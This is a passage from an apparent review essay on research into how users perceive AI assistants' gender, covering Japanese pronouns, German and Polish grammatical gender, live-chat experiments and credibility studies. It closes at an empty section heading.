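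This does not contradict Duan, McNeese and Li, because Prakash varied different features. "The old town is really beautiful" contains an intensifier but no apology, deference or doubt. Intensifiers are common in women's speech according to the word counts, but a stereotype about them is less familiar than the one about apologies. Both sets of results would make sense if readers respond to features they have heard are typical of women, rather than to those that best distinguish women's speech from men's. Testing this would require both kinds of feature in one experiment.

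An earlier study by Vanderlyn and colleagues, which Prakash describes, is harder to reconcile with the stereotype. They gave a chatbot different writing styles and no other sign of gender. People tended to see the passive version as male, although passivity is stereotypically feminine. When the chatbot was empathetic, 35% of participants thought it shared their gender. Empathy may therefore make some readers feel that the chatbot is like them, so its perceived gender would depend on the reader. But 35% is a minority, and chance alone would produce a fair number of matches when people choose between a few genders.

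Prakash also reports a null result from Bastiansen and colleagues, who gave chatbots gendered names, pronouns and emojis and varied how warmly they wrote. Warm language had no significant effect on how competent, trustworthy or helpful people found the chatbots, whichever gender the chatbot had. They suggested that the conversations might have been too short or the warmth too faint, or that participants might have noticed their own stereotypes and corrected for them. Whatever the reason, a cue that changes an assistant's perceived gender may not change how much people trust it.

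### What counts as a stereotype of a machine

Duan, McNeese and Li also worked with Guo Freeman on *A Scoping Review of Gender Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a wider survey of more than 20 years of research. They found "little conceptual clarity or consistency" about what a gender stereotype of AI is. The review covers 89 studies in 73 papers, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI.

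The review sorts the stereotypes into beliefs about *traits*, such as being assertive or gentle, and beliefs about *domains*, the jobs and subjects that suit a machine. Researchers have also counted trust, liking, obedience and willingness to use the machine again as signs of stereotyping. Three hypothetical studies of the apologetic pasta assistant could all report a gender stereotype of AI while measuring different things. People might rate the assistant as gentle in the first, say it would be better at childcare than at car repair in the second, and ignore its advice in the third. Any one of these results could easily occur without the others.

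The definition of a trait stereotype is especially hard to apply to assistants with no stated gender. OwnYourAI's summary defines it as a characteristic that people ascribe to an AI "by reason only of its perceived gender representation". But people have another reason to call the apologetic assistant sympathetic, since it has just expressed sympathy, and to call an assistant caring when it specialises in childcare. Such ratings show that people understood what they read, and they needn't involve gender.

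Evidence of a gender stereotype is stronger when people judge an assistant on something its words don't address. If an assistant apologises about pasta and people think it would be bad at fixing engines, a stereotype of women is a plausible explanation, because the apology gives them little reason to think so. But apologising may also make the assistant seem unsure of itself in general. Asking about a second unfamiliar task, one that people associate with women, would help separate these explanations. General doubt should lower both ratings, while a gender stereotype should lower the engine rating and raise the other or leave it unchanged.

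Some entries in the review's lists are debatable too. The review lists intelligence and knowledge as stereotypically masculine traits, although Americans have largely stopped thinking that men are more competent than women. A researcher who relies on the list could record "knowledgeable" as a masculine judgement when the participant did not mean it that way. The review also lists tour guide as a feminine occupation, but Prakash had chosen that job for its weak gender associations and had checked it in a preliminary study. If people associate guiding tourists with women, all three of Prakash's chatbots may have seemed somewhat feminine from the start, leaving less room for the wording to make a difference.

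Most of the research is about machines with bodies or voices. Robots account for 64% of it and chatbots for 8%, or about seven studies. Researchers signalled gender by voice in 42 studies, by appearance in 40 and by name in 23. Findings about a robot with a woman's face may not apply to a few lines of text, where the cue is much weaker and the reader may not notice a gender.

OwnYourAI lists a recommendation from the review that researchers ask participants which gender a machine was meant to have and exclude those who get it wrong. This makes some sense for a robot with a female voice, because a participant who took it for male did not experience the intended condition. It would be risky in studies of neutral assistants, because the participants who get it wrong are the ones who read a gender into the assistant. Excluding them would remove the effect being studied and make the assistant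 appear far more neutral than it was.

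## First-person pronouns in Japanese and grammatical gender in German

In English, an assistant can call itself "I" without indicating a gender. This is harder in many other languages. Japanese has several words for "I", most of which suggest a man or a woman. Polish speakers use a different verb ending in "I did" depending on their sex. German has only one "I", but every German noun has a grammatical gender, including the nouns for a robot. In such languages, a gender cue can be part of the grammar, so a designer can't remove it just by making the tone more neutral.

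### Ten ways to write "I"

In public, adults of both sexes use *watashi*, the most common Japanese word for "I". In private, *watashi* is more typical of women and *atashi* is more feminine still, while men tend to use *boku* or *ore*. According to *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, elementary school teachers and textbooks push boys towards *boku* and girls towards *watashi*. The pronouns also suggest age, region and formality. *Washi* brings to mind an old man from the countryside. These pronouns are part of *role language*, speech styles that people associate with particular social groups. As Digital Orientalist's *Suggesting a Language-Specific Gender Perspective for AI Translation Research* (2026) explains, role language also includes verb endings and the particles at the end of a sentence.

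*Silver-Tongued and Sundry* reports an experiment from August 2023 in which ChatGPT used ten of these words, counting two spellings of *watashi* separately. The 201 participants came from Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and Kinki, the region around Osaka, and two thirds of them had never used a chatbot. Each watched ten silent videos of about 30 seconds, in which "the AI" answered a user in writing about a neutral topic such as Mount Fuji. The researchers told ChatGPT to use a different word for "I" in each video and include it in every reply. They kept the polite sentence endings the same, but other wording varied slightly because ChatGPT generated each conversation separately.

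After each video, participants described the AI as feminine, masculine, ambiguous (a mixture of the two) or genderless, or wrote in another answer. Separate "ambiguous" and "genderless" options were better than a single "neutral" one, because seeming partly male and partly female differs from seeming to have no gender. Participants also estimated the AI's age and described the kind of person it brought to mind.

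A follow-up by the same team, Fujii, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Inter(sectional) Alia(s)*, gives the rough percentages in this table.

| Word for "I" | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *watashi* (kanji) | neutral | mostly ambiguous or genderless, sometimes feminine |
| *watashi* (hiragana) | feminine | more feminine than in kanji, but also ambiguous |
| *atashi* | feminine | feminine |
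| *boku* | masculine | masculine (over 90% of answers) |
| *ore* | more masculine than *boku* | masculine, but no more than *boku* |
| *watakushi* | neutral, not young, urban, formal | no single gender; middle-aged, formal |
| *atakushi* | feminine, not young, urban, formal | feminine, adult, formal |
| *uchi* | feminine, casual, no particular age or region | feminine, casual, young, rural |
| *jibun* | masculine, urban, formal, no particular age | masculine (about 70%), adult, formal |
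| *washi* | masculine, older, rural, casual | as predicted |

*Watashi* can be written in kanji, the characters that Japanese borrowed from Chinese, or in hiragana, which spells out the syllables. Both spellings sound the same, so readers of a text chatbot can pick up a gender cue that listeners could not hear.

Of the 14 predictions, the paper lists six as supported, five as partly supported and three as failed. One of the six, that a neutral word would draw a fair share of masculine answers, is doubtful because *watashi* in kanji drew few. The paper's discussion section therefore describes this prediction as only partly supported.

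The response format may explain why *ore* didn't score as more masculine than *boku*. When over 90% of people already call *boku* masculine, *ore* has little room to score higher, and a choice between categories can't show that one masculine word is more masculine than another.

The other two failed predictions concerned region. The researchers expected *washi* to seem less masculine than *boku* and *ore* in Kinki, where older women have also used it, but the only sign of such a difference was in Kanto. They expected *uchi* to seem less feminine than *watashi* and *atashi* in Kanto, but people in both regions found it more feminine than *watashi*. Both predictions relied on classifying Kinki as rural, which is questionable because the region contains Osaka, Kyoto and Kobe.

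The experiment is good evidence that a pronoun can change an assistant's perceived gender, but it probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. Anyone who watches ten nearly identical videos will notice that the pronoun keeps changing. Japanese speakers also usually omit "I". Fujii and colleagues cite a study of 330 minutes of conversation in which people left out about 84.5% of possible first-person subjects. An assistant that did the same would give its readers far fewer cues than one instructed to use *boku* in every reply.

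### Adding a voice

In the 2025 follow-up, 204 people heard three ChatGPT voices: Juniper, which the researchers considered feminine; Ember, which they considered masculine; and Breeze, which they expected to seem neutral. The voices used five of the pronouns, called themselves "AI", or did not refer to themselves.

Perceived gender mostly followed the voice. When Ember used no pronoun, 203 of the 204 participants called it masculine, and *watashi* made almost no difference. Most people also heard Breeze as masculine, which spoiled the planned test of pronouns in a neutral voice. Pronouns had much effect only when they clearly mismatched the voice. Juniper's gender seemed more ambiguous when it used *boku*, as did Ember's and Breeze's when they used *atashi*.

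A designer who pairs a voice with a mismatched pronoun to hide an assistant's gender may evoke another stereotype for some listeners. Eleven descriptions of Breeze with *atashi* and eight of Ember with *atashi* used words such as "gay" or *onee*, a term for an effeminate way of speaking that Japanese television associates with gay men.

The descriptions also bear on perceived expertise. Participants often described Ember as smart or businesslike, and Fujii and colleagues suggest that masculine voices may generally seem more intelligent. But across the three conditions without a strongly gendered pronoun, such descriptions appeared 60 times for Ember, 35 for the feminine Juniper and only 16 for Breeze, although most people heard Breeze as a man. Age may explain the difference better, since Ember came across as an older man than Breeze.

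### A robot with a masculine, feminine or neuter noun

Japanese speakers choose their first-person pronouns, so listeners can infer something from the choice, whereas a German noun's gender is fixed. *Maschine* ("machine") is feminine although machines have no sex, and *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter. A noun's gender should therefore be a much weaker cue than a pronoun under the odds rule.

Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023), in *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, tested whether grammatical gender acts as a cue. They first asked 41 German speakers and 41 people who spoke only English to rate pictures of 15 robots from 0 (male) to 100 (female). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. However, the German instructions used the neuter phrase for "the robotic system", so this was a weak test of whether the masculine word *Roboter* makes German speakers think of a man. The robots' bodies clearly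 affected the ratings, which averaged 48 for the least human-like robots and 34, closer to the male end, for the most human-like.

The second study varied the grammatical gender of the noun describing the robots. Each of 111 German participants read about a robotic *Automat* (masculine), *Maschine* (feminine) or *System* (neuter), then saw four robots that earlier raters had found neutral. They named each robot and then rated its gender on the same scale. The average ratings were 43.7 for the masculine noun, 42.2 for the feminine and 43.6 for the neuter, so grammatical gender made no detectable difference.

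The names did vary. The table shows how many of each kind people gave, out of 148 per noun. Functional names include "helper", and nicknames include "Fiffy".

| Noun | Male names | Female names | Nicknames | Functional names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 35 (24%) | 7 (5%) | 53 (36%) | 53 (36%) |
| Feminine | 24 (16%) | 4 (3%) | 47 (32%) | 73 (49%) |
| Neuter | 18 (12%) | 8 (5%) | 30 (20%) | 92 (62%) |

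Roesler and colleagues conclude that a masculine noun tends to strengthen the impression that a robot is male, and that asking people to name a robot can detect subtle effects that a rating scale misses. The evidence for the first claim is weak. The difference in male names just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and even that figure is too favourable because the test treated all 444 names as independent. Each person gave four names, and someone who gives one robot a male name is likely to give the next one a male name too.

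The differences in nicknames and functional names were significant, but they came from exploratory tests with the same weakness. They may also have a cause other than grammar, because the three nouns differ in meaning. "System" is the most abstract, which may be why it received so many functional names.

If grammar did affect the names, it seems to have changed how readily people gave a robot a human name more than whether that name was male or female. People chose the fewest female names after the feminine noun. Among the human names, 35 of 42 (83%) were male after the masculine noun and 24 of 28 (86%) after the feminine one.

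Research on other objects is also mixed. Fatemi, Mertins and Schroeder found in *The influence of grammatical gender on cognition* that a noun's gender affected how German speakers described objects, especially in the first adjectives they produced. Speakers of Farsi, which has no grammatical gender, showed no such effect. In a well-known earlier study, Spanish and German speakers supposedly described a key in feminine or masculine terms to match its gender in their language, but the study was never published in full and later researchers failed to reproduce the result. The genders of *Chatbot*, which is masculine, and *KI*, the feminine abbreviation for artificial intelligence, probably matter little to German users.

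### Translating an assistant that calls itself "I"

A product can change gender between languages. Apple once did this deliberately with Siri, whose default voice was female in 17 of 21 languages and male in the rest, according to *Alexa, Google, Siri*. A text chatbot can change gender without anybody deciding that it should. In Polish, "I fixed the fault in line 12" begins with *naprawiłem* if the speaker is a man and *naprawiłam* if the speaker is a woman. "Ready" also has two forms, *gotowy* and *gotowa*, as Dawidek (2026) points out in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*. The problem grows as assistants take on longer tasks, because reporting on finished work constantly requires the past tense.

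Software that has to choose a gendered form often follows stereotypes. The blog post *Gender bias in ChatGPT* describes a 2012 test in which Google Translate put "I wash the dishes" into Hebrew as a woman would say it and "I wash the car" as a man would. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design* describes a test of 24 language models on 71,000 sentences in 30 European languages. The models linked the feminine most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and the masculine with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones. The sentences were not about AI assistants, so the results don't establish which forms a model will use for itself.

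The evidence on that is anecdotal. In Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?*, the researcher Karolina Drożdż recounts asking ChatGPT in Polish for help choosing a cosmetic, and it then began using feminine forms for itself. Its explanation was that feminine forms suit helping and advising, while masculine forms suit technical subjects. This was a single conversation, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Dawidek also writes that models often copy the user's gendered forms or switch between genders, but the paper tested how software splits up Polish words and did not measure this behaviour.

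If Drożdż's conversation is typical, it matters for representational harm. In Polish, an assistant's verb endings can mark its gender, whereas English readers have to supply the gender themselves. A chatbot that uses feminine forms when discussing face cream and masculine forms when discussing code reproduces a stereotype in its own words, and critics can show this by counting the verb endings.

Using the masculine throughout would prevent the switching, but it wouldn't clearly make the assistant neutral. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes how French, German and Dutch speakers use masculine forms for mixed groups and for people whose gender is irrelevant. Polish has the same convention, according to *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025). Polish readers might read *naprawiłem* as a default form or as a man speaking, and only an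 experiment could show which.

Often the simplest solution is to avoid gendered forms. A Japanese assistant can leave out "I", and a Polish one can use the present tense, which doesn't mark the speaker's gender. Amazon's *Use Hindi in Your Alexa Skill* gives developers a passive Hindi phrase for "I can't do that", roughly "this cannot be done by me", in place of the feminine verb. But such phrases can sound stiff, and Amazon's *The Alexa Personality* lists "impersonal" among the things Alexa should not be.

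The Polish endings would also help researchers separate the effect of perceived gender from the effect of wording, which is hard to do with hedges. *Naprawiłem* and *naprawiłam* both mean "I repaired" and express the same confidence, but they differ by one letter. If Polish users trusted one version more than the other, the assistant's perceived gender would be the most likely reason. Japanese pronouns are less suitable because they also change the assistant's apparent age and formality.

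## Live conversations with models told to sound masculine, feminine or neither

In most studies so far, researchers fixed the wording in advance, and participants often only watched a video of the chatbot. Language models write new replies for each user, so perceived gender may also depend on how a conversation develops. In October 2026, Fadaei and colleagues tested the first link in the chain, from wording to perceived gender, in a preregistered experiment. They had 1,060 American adults chat live with a model and rate how masculine or feminine it seemed.

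Each participant had five three-minute conversations with one model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers analysed 5,264 conversations after excluding failed chats. They told participants from the start that they would be talking to AI. Afterwards, 90% believed they had talked to AI and only 2% thought their partner was human, so few can have been picturing a person when they called a chatbot masculine.

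### Seven instructions and a matching scale

Before each chat, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction containing a number from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"), with 3 meaning "neither masculine nor feminine". They told it to let the number shape its tone, wording and communication style. They gave no examples of masculine or feminine writing because they wanted to see what the models would produce without them.

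The rest of the instruction was the same at every level. The researchers asked for casual, human-like messages of at most 200 characters and ruled out emojis and any mention of a name or gender. They also assigned a topic at random: commuting, relationships, sports or none.

Participants then rated their chat partner on a scale with the same seven labels and explained their choice. About half saw the masculine end first and the rest saw the feminine end first, so a habit of picking answers from one side could not bias the results.

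| Instruction to the model | Average rating | Median rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 2 | 1.36 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 3, neither | 2.73 | 3 | 1.30 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 3 | 1.34 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 5 | 1.49 |

The average rose at every step, so the models could express gender in a way that strangers recognised. The two extremes were 2.51 points apart (*d* = 1.7), an effect about three times as large as that of emotional support in Wong and Kim's last study. Neighbouring levels were much harder to tell apart, with only 0.22 points between "very masculine" and "moderately masculine".

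A whole writing style seems to be a far stronger cue than a single feature. When Prakash added intensifiers to a chatbot's messages, people rated its femininity 4.16 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.29 for the plain version. With 31 people in each group, even that gap could have been due to chance.

### Why the averages stayed near the middle

If participants' ratings had matched the models' instructions exactly, the averages would have run from 0 to 6 instead of from 1.76 to 4.27. The narrower range doesn't show that participants were wrong, since a model has no gender and people disagree about what "very masculine" writing is. Fadaei and colleagues point out that a moderate average can come from people who all had a moderate impression or from people who disagreed.

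Judging by the medians, both probably happened. When the instruction was "very feminine", at least half of the ratings were 5 or 6. The average was only 4.27, so the lower half must have averaged about 3.5 at most, which is close to neutral. Many participants therefore had a clear impression of femininity, while many others had little or none. When the instruction was "very masculine", at least half of the ratings were 2 or higher, so many participants had only a slight impression of masculinity at best. One possible reason is that people are used to brief, direct text messages but notice when a stranger calls them "sweetie".

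The scale's limits also move averages toward the midpoint. Someone who disagrees that a chatbot is "very masculine" can only rate it as more feminine, because the scale starts at 0. Some participants were also reluctant to rely on stereotypes, which may have led them to choose the midpoint regardless of what they had read.

### The neutral instruction

When the researchers asked for language that was neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3. With 737 such chats, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median was exactly 3.

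The lean appeared mainly in the middle of the scale. The ratings for "very masculine" and "very feminine" were almost equally far from the midpoint (1.24 and 1.27 points), but "slightly masculine" was 0.73 points away and "slightly feminine" only 0.52. A male default could produce this pattern, because readers' prior assumptions should matter most when the wording gives them few cues. A straight line between the averages suggests that a model would have to aim about a third of the way from "neither" to "slightly feminine" to seem neutral.

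However, the models may also have written in a slightly masculine way. The researchers asked for neutral language as a point on a scale from masculine to feminine, so even the neutral models were following an instruction about gender. Fadaei and colleagues therefore warn against treating 2.73 as the rating an assistant would get without such an instruction. They also told participants in advance that they would be judging gender, which few people do when they ask a chatbot for help.

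Surveys about ordinary use avoid the first of these problems, though they still ask about gender. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 46.6% saw them as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female and 15.7% as more female than male. The others saw them as both or were unsure. Of those who leaned one way, 62% leaned male.

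Far fewer people gave ChatGPT a gender in Verasight's American poll from the same month. But that poll asked what people believed ChatGPT to be, whereas the British survey's "more male than female" describes an impression. The British survey is therefore better evidence about the impressions people form in everyday use, and it supports a modest male lean, although these figures exclude people who rarely use chatbots.

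### Women and men as readers

Women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did when the instruction was slightly masculine, neutral or slightly feminine. The two groups gave similar ratings for the most masculine and most feminine instructions. For the neutral instruction, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), which implies a gap of about 0.2 points in groups of this size. If so, men's average was also below 3, and both groups' average ratings were on the masculine side of the scale.

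That one result would be weak evidence by itself, since testing seven levels gives seven chances of finding a difference. It is more credible because the difference went in the same direction at all three middle levels and for all three models, although it was very small for GPT-5.5.

The result also counts against the idea that people generally project their own gender onto a chatbot. Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021) suggested this in *It seemed like an annoying woman*, after 127 Americans had asked a chatbot about exam registration. Of those who used the empathetic version, 35% gave it their own gender and 5% gave it the opposite one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If people generally did this, women in the newer experiment should have rated the models as more feminine than men did. Projection may happen only in some situations, such as when a chatbot sympathises with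 the user over a missed deadline.

### Differences between topics and models

When the researchers asked the models for masculine language, participants found chats about sports the most masculine and chats about relationships the least, with commuting and free conversation in between. The same order appeared with all three models but became less clear as the instructions became more feminine. The topic may have little further effect on how a chat comes across when the wording is already strongly feminine.

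The researchers chose these topics because American men spend more time on sport and exercise, while women spend more on socialising. But the topic may have affected the ratings by changing the wording. A model told to sound masculine might use more slang when discussing basketball than when discussing a break-up, and participants wrote half of every conversation. The results therefore don't show how much a topic matters when the style stays the same. They are also weak evidence about expertise framing, since nobody presented the chatbots as experts on sport or relationships.

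GPT-5.5 generally seemed less masculine than the other models when the researchers asked for masculine language, while Mistral Medium 3.5 seemed the most feminine when they asked for feminine language. In the transcripts they describe, GPT-5.5 used interjections and punctuation more sparingly. One participant compared a moderately feminine Claude to a teenage girl, and another called a very masculine Mistral a "gym bro".

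Some of the difference may come from conversation length. Participants averaged 6.9 exchanges with Mistral, 5.1 with GPT-5.5 and 4.9 with Claude, so Mistral had more opportunities to give cues. Conversation length can't explain why GPT-5.5 seemed less masculine than Claude, which had slightly fewer exchanges. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* also reports that models share gender stereotypes but express them to different degrees. A company that moves its assistant to another model could therefore change the assistant's perceived gender without changing its instructions.

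### The cues people named

In the feminine conversations, the models wrote longer messages, used interjections such as "aww" and "oooh", and called people "sweetie" or "darling". Participants described this style as warm, cheerful or flowery, though some found it annoying or felt treated like children. Participants were also divided over the shorter, more direct messages in the masculine conversations.

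Small details could outweigh the general style. One participant rated GPT-5.5 as slightly feminine because it had said "honey". Another thought of yoga as feminine and basketball as masculine, although both came up under the topic of sports.

Several people questioned their own reasoning as they wrote it down. One participant treated football as a sign of masculinity and then added, "I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". Another chose the midpoint because both men and women can enjoy basketball. The first person noticed the stereotype but still reported the impression, while the second may have had the same impression and kept it out of the rating. If many people did this, the average ratings understate how strongly the wording suggested a gender.

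A non-binary participant compared one neutral chatbot to the mother of a school soccer player and rated it slightly feminine. The comparison implies an age and a way of life as well as a gender, and the researchers had not asked the model to convey any of these. Only 19 participants identified as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, too few to compare usefully with the other groups.

Explanations like these are a good source of hypotheses about cues, but people don't always know why they formed an impression, as the 1997 tutoring experiment showed. Fadaei and colleagues present their quotations as illustrations and did not count how often each cue appeared. A better test of which cues mattered would be to count pet names, interjections and words per message in all the transcripts and compare the counts with the ratings.

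The earlier study gives some support to the idea that length and an impersonal tone act as gender cues. A few participants in the experiment by Vanderlyn and colleagues said that short replies made them think of a man and long, detailed ones of a woman. The version that Prakash described as passive avoided personal pronouns and read like an official notice, with sentences such as "Belated registrations are not accepted by the examination office". Of the 12 people who gave this version a gender, 10 chose male, which fits the stereotype of men as factual and detached. This result seemed puzzling when "passive" suggested a meek personality, but the word describes only the version's grammar.

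The cues in the feminine chats are very different from the apologies and hedges that Duan, McNeese and Li studied, and from the way most assistants write. Assistants don't normally call the user "darling", for example. People can ask for a different tone, but Enock and Margetts found that about three quarters of regular users leave the settings alone. The experiment is good evidence that readers recognise these styles, but not that ordinary products use them. The chats were also more like text messages between acquaintances than requests for help, with a median of five exchanges and no room for a long answer. The researchers measured neither trust nor perceived expertise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that seemed very feminine was more credible than a masculine one, less credible or no different.

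### Interviews with daily users

*Beyond or within the binary?* interviewed 12 daily users of generative AI, aged 18 to 27, for 30 to 50 minutes each about the systems they used, whether these seemed gendered and why. The interviews are useful for understanding how perceived gender develops when someone uses an assistant every day, which a three-minute chat can't show.

Participants often pictured a particular kind of person. One said that a chatbot's logical, lecturing manner resembled a paternalistic older male student or adviser. Two who had turned to AI for emotional support thought of a mother or older sister, and of an older female psychologist. These descriptions combine gender with age and authority, so a user who defers to the imagined adviser may be responding to the adviser's seniority, which a study that measured only perceived gender would miss.

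The lecturing adviser also complicates the link between masculinity and short replies, because lectures are usually long. This style would hardly have fit within the 200 characters of the American experiment. The main thing lecturing and terseness share is a lack of warmth, which may be the more important cue.

The task also affected which gender, if any, people perceived. Participants tended to see AI as a genderless or masculine tool during coding or academic writing, but mostly saw it as female in casual or emotional conversations. One participant compared the chatbot DeepSeek to a male engineering student and its rival Kimi to a female arts student, because DeepSeek was good at structured outlines and Kimi at polishing prose. The participant admitted that this was a stereotype.

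Sometimes the user chose the gender first. One woman wanted to understand a man she was attracted to and decided to treat ChatGPT as male because "a guy understands a guy better". She never told it to act like a man, but she felt its answers took a male point of view. An experiment that assigns gendered cues to participants would not reveal this, because the perceived gender came from what the user wanted.

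One participant said that the impression made by a chatbot's picture faded with continued use, but for people who confided in an assistant, the sense of its gender grew stronger. A single-session study could therefore overestimate how strongly people who use AI as a tool perceive its gender, and underestimate this for people who use it as a confidant.

Most participants said they felt safer with an AI they saw as female, and trusted it more, when the subject was emotionally sensitive. But the kindness of the replies may have increased their trust directly, whatever gender they perceived, and interviews can't separate this effect from that of perceived gender.

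The sample was small and narrow. The researchers found participants partly through personal networks, and eight of the 12 worked or studied in library and information science. All 12 had used Doubao, a chatbot with a female cartoon avatar, so some of their impressions came from the avatar rather than the wording.

The most serious problem is that the interview itself may have created some of the impressions. Two participants said they had not been aware of giving AI a gender until the researchers asked. *Beyond or within the binary?* treats these perceptions as largely subconscious until the interview revealed them, but the participants may equally have formed them on the spot. Their spoken pronouns would not settle this, because the Mandarin words for "he", "she" and "it" sound the same. The written forms differ, so messages they sent friends before the interview that mention a chatbot would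 be better evidence.

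## Credibility when an assistant's perceived gender does not fit its task

People may believe a feminine assistant about a toddler's diet but doubt the same assistant about a car engine. In *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine...*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) tested whether credibility depends on this kind of fit between perceived gender and task. Participants evaluated assistants that appeared female or male and did a stereotypically feminine or masculine task.

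Videira and DeAndrea treated credibility as a combination of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Competence is much the same as perceived expertise, trustworthiness is whether the assistant seems honest, and goodwill is whether it seems to care about the user's interests. An assistant can rate high on one and low on another, just as a car salesman can know a lot about engines but not care what the buyer can afford.

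Assistants perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility of all on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants perceived as masculine did not depend on the task. Participants did not prefer female assistants overall.

The new result is similar to that of the 1997 tutoring experiment. The later test in Davis did not reproduce the 1997 result, so it matters whether the new result can be reproduced elsewhere.

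Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because researchers can randomly assign who gets a female assistant but not who finds it very feminine. People with strong gender stereotypes may be more likely both to see a female assistant as very feminine and to doubt what it tells them about engines. In that case, making the assistant more feminine might not reduce its credibility with anyone else.

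### One assistant for both kinds of question

The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow the pattern that Videira and DeAndrea found. On a credibility scale from 1 to 7, people give a very feminine assistant 5.5 when it plans a child's birthday party and 4.5 when it diagnoses a noisy gearbox, while they give a masculine assistant 5 on both tasks.

Someone who asks equal numbers of both kinds of question finds the two assistants equally credible on average. If 80% of the questions are about gearboxes, the feminine assistant averages 4.7 and the masculine one still averages 5. A company could therefore find that users trust its feminine assistant less because they ask mostly technical questions, even if they have no general bias against feminine assistants.

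Steady credibility is only an advantage if accuracy is steady too. If both assistants are as accurate about gearboxes as about parties, people have no good reason to believe the feminine one less about gearboxes. But if both are much less accurate about gearboxes, the user of the masculine assistant is at greater risk, because they trust it equally on both subjects. The user of the feminine assistant is more cautious about gearboxes, but because of its perceived gender rather than its accuracy.

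A non-gendered assistant may avoid some of the mismatch because its perceived gender can change with the task, as ChatGPT's did in Wong and Kim's last study. A name or voice stays the same when the user switches from asking about parties to asking about gearboxes. Duan, McNeese and Li's work on expertise framing also suggests that the field matters.

Credibility is harder to predict when a conversation changes subject. Someone might spend half an hour getting sympathy about a toddler who won't sleep and then ask the same chatbot about refinancing the mortgage. The feminine impression from the first half could carry over and make the financial advice less credible, or the new topic could create a different impression. Researchers could test this by changing the subject halfway through a chat and asking about credibility before and after.

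### Why only feminine assistants depend on the task

The idea that gender should fit the task predates chatbots. Grassini and colleagues (2026, *International Journal of Social Robotics*) describe studies in which people evaluated robots more positively when the robots' perceived gender matched the stereotype for a job such as healthcare or security.

People apply similar expectations to assistants with no gender. *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023) asked participants how masculine or feminine a chatbot or similar agent should be in different situations. Participants thought it should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. The strength of this expectation varied with *hostile sexism*, which is open antagonism toward women, including the belief that they try to gain power over men.

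However, a simple preference for fit can't explain the asymmetry. Such a preference should make a masculine assistant lose credibility on feminine tasks, but in Videira and DeAndrea's study it did not.

One explanation is that people treat male as the norm. They may hardly notice that an assistant is masculine and judge it mainly on its work, whereas a feminine assistant makes them think about gender and what women are supposed to be good at. Hostile sexism could also produce the asymmetry, because people who resent women competing with men have a reason to mark down a feminine assistant on a masculine task but no equivalent reason to mark down a masculine assistant giving childcare advice. Measuring participants' sexism along with credibility would help test this second explanation.

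Another possible, simpler explanation is that the feminine result is about assistants that seemed *very* feminine, so a moderately masculine assistant may not be a fair comparison. An assistant as masculine as the "gym bro" in Fadaei and colleagues' live chats might well lose credibility when advising on a newborn's feeding schedule.

In *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha (2025) describe work by Nickel and Meyer that found a different asymmetry. People saw male agents as more competent than female ones in masculine subjects and jobs. They saw female agents as more emotionally attuned on feminine subjects, but not necessarily more competent in feminine jobs. If the same is true of Videira and DeAndrea's assistants, the feminine ones may owe some of their high credibility on feminine tasks to goodwill rather than competence.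 A user who finds an assistant more caring but no more knowledgeable has no additional reason to believe its advice on, for example, a baby's fever.

### A chatbot called Pia, Tom or nothing

Brünker and colleagues ran an experiment with German speakers, who used a chatbot to choose a co-worker for a project such as creating a website. One group got a chatbot named Pia, another got one named Tom, and a third got one with no name. Pia and Tom introduced themselves in a recorded voice as well as in text, while the nameless chatbot used only text. The researchers left out faces because an attractive one might affect trust by itself.

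The paper's abstract does not match its results section. According to the abstract, the sample was 179 people, and gendered cues made the chatbot seem more likeable and more competent. The results section gives a sample of 198 and contains no separate test of either quality. It does report trust, which averaged 3.89 for each of the gendered chatbots, Pia and Tom, and 3.90 for the nameless one. The results section is more reliable because it gives the averages and the statistical tests, so the abstract's claim about competence should carry little weight.

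Although the averages were identical, the true difference between Pia and Tom could plausibly be as much as 0.3 points in either direction, or about a third of a standard deviation. This estimate is based on the spread of the answers and assumes groups of about equal size. The researchers had calculated that they needed 264 people. The study is therefore evidence against a medium or large difference in trust, but it could easily have missed a small one.

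This result also doesn't contradict Videira and DeAndrea. Everyone had the same task, choosing a colleague for a project, which is neither clearly masculine nor clearly feminine. If a very feminine assistant does best on feminine tasks and worst on masculine ones, it should fall somewhere in the middle on a task like this, close to a masculine assistant. Pia also may not have seemed very feminine. We can't check, because the questionnaire that Brünker and colleagues describe did not ask how masculine or feminine the chatbot seemed.

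### Four voices giving medical advice

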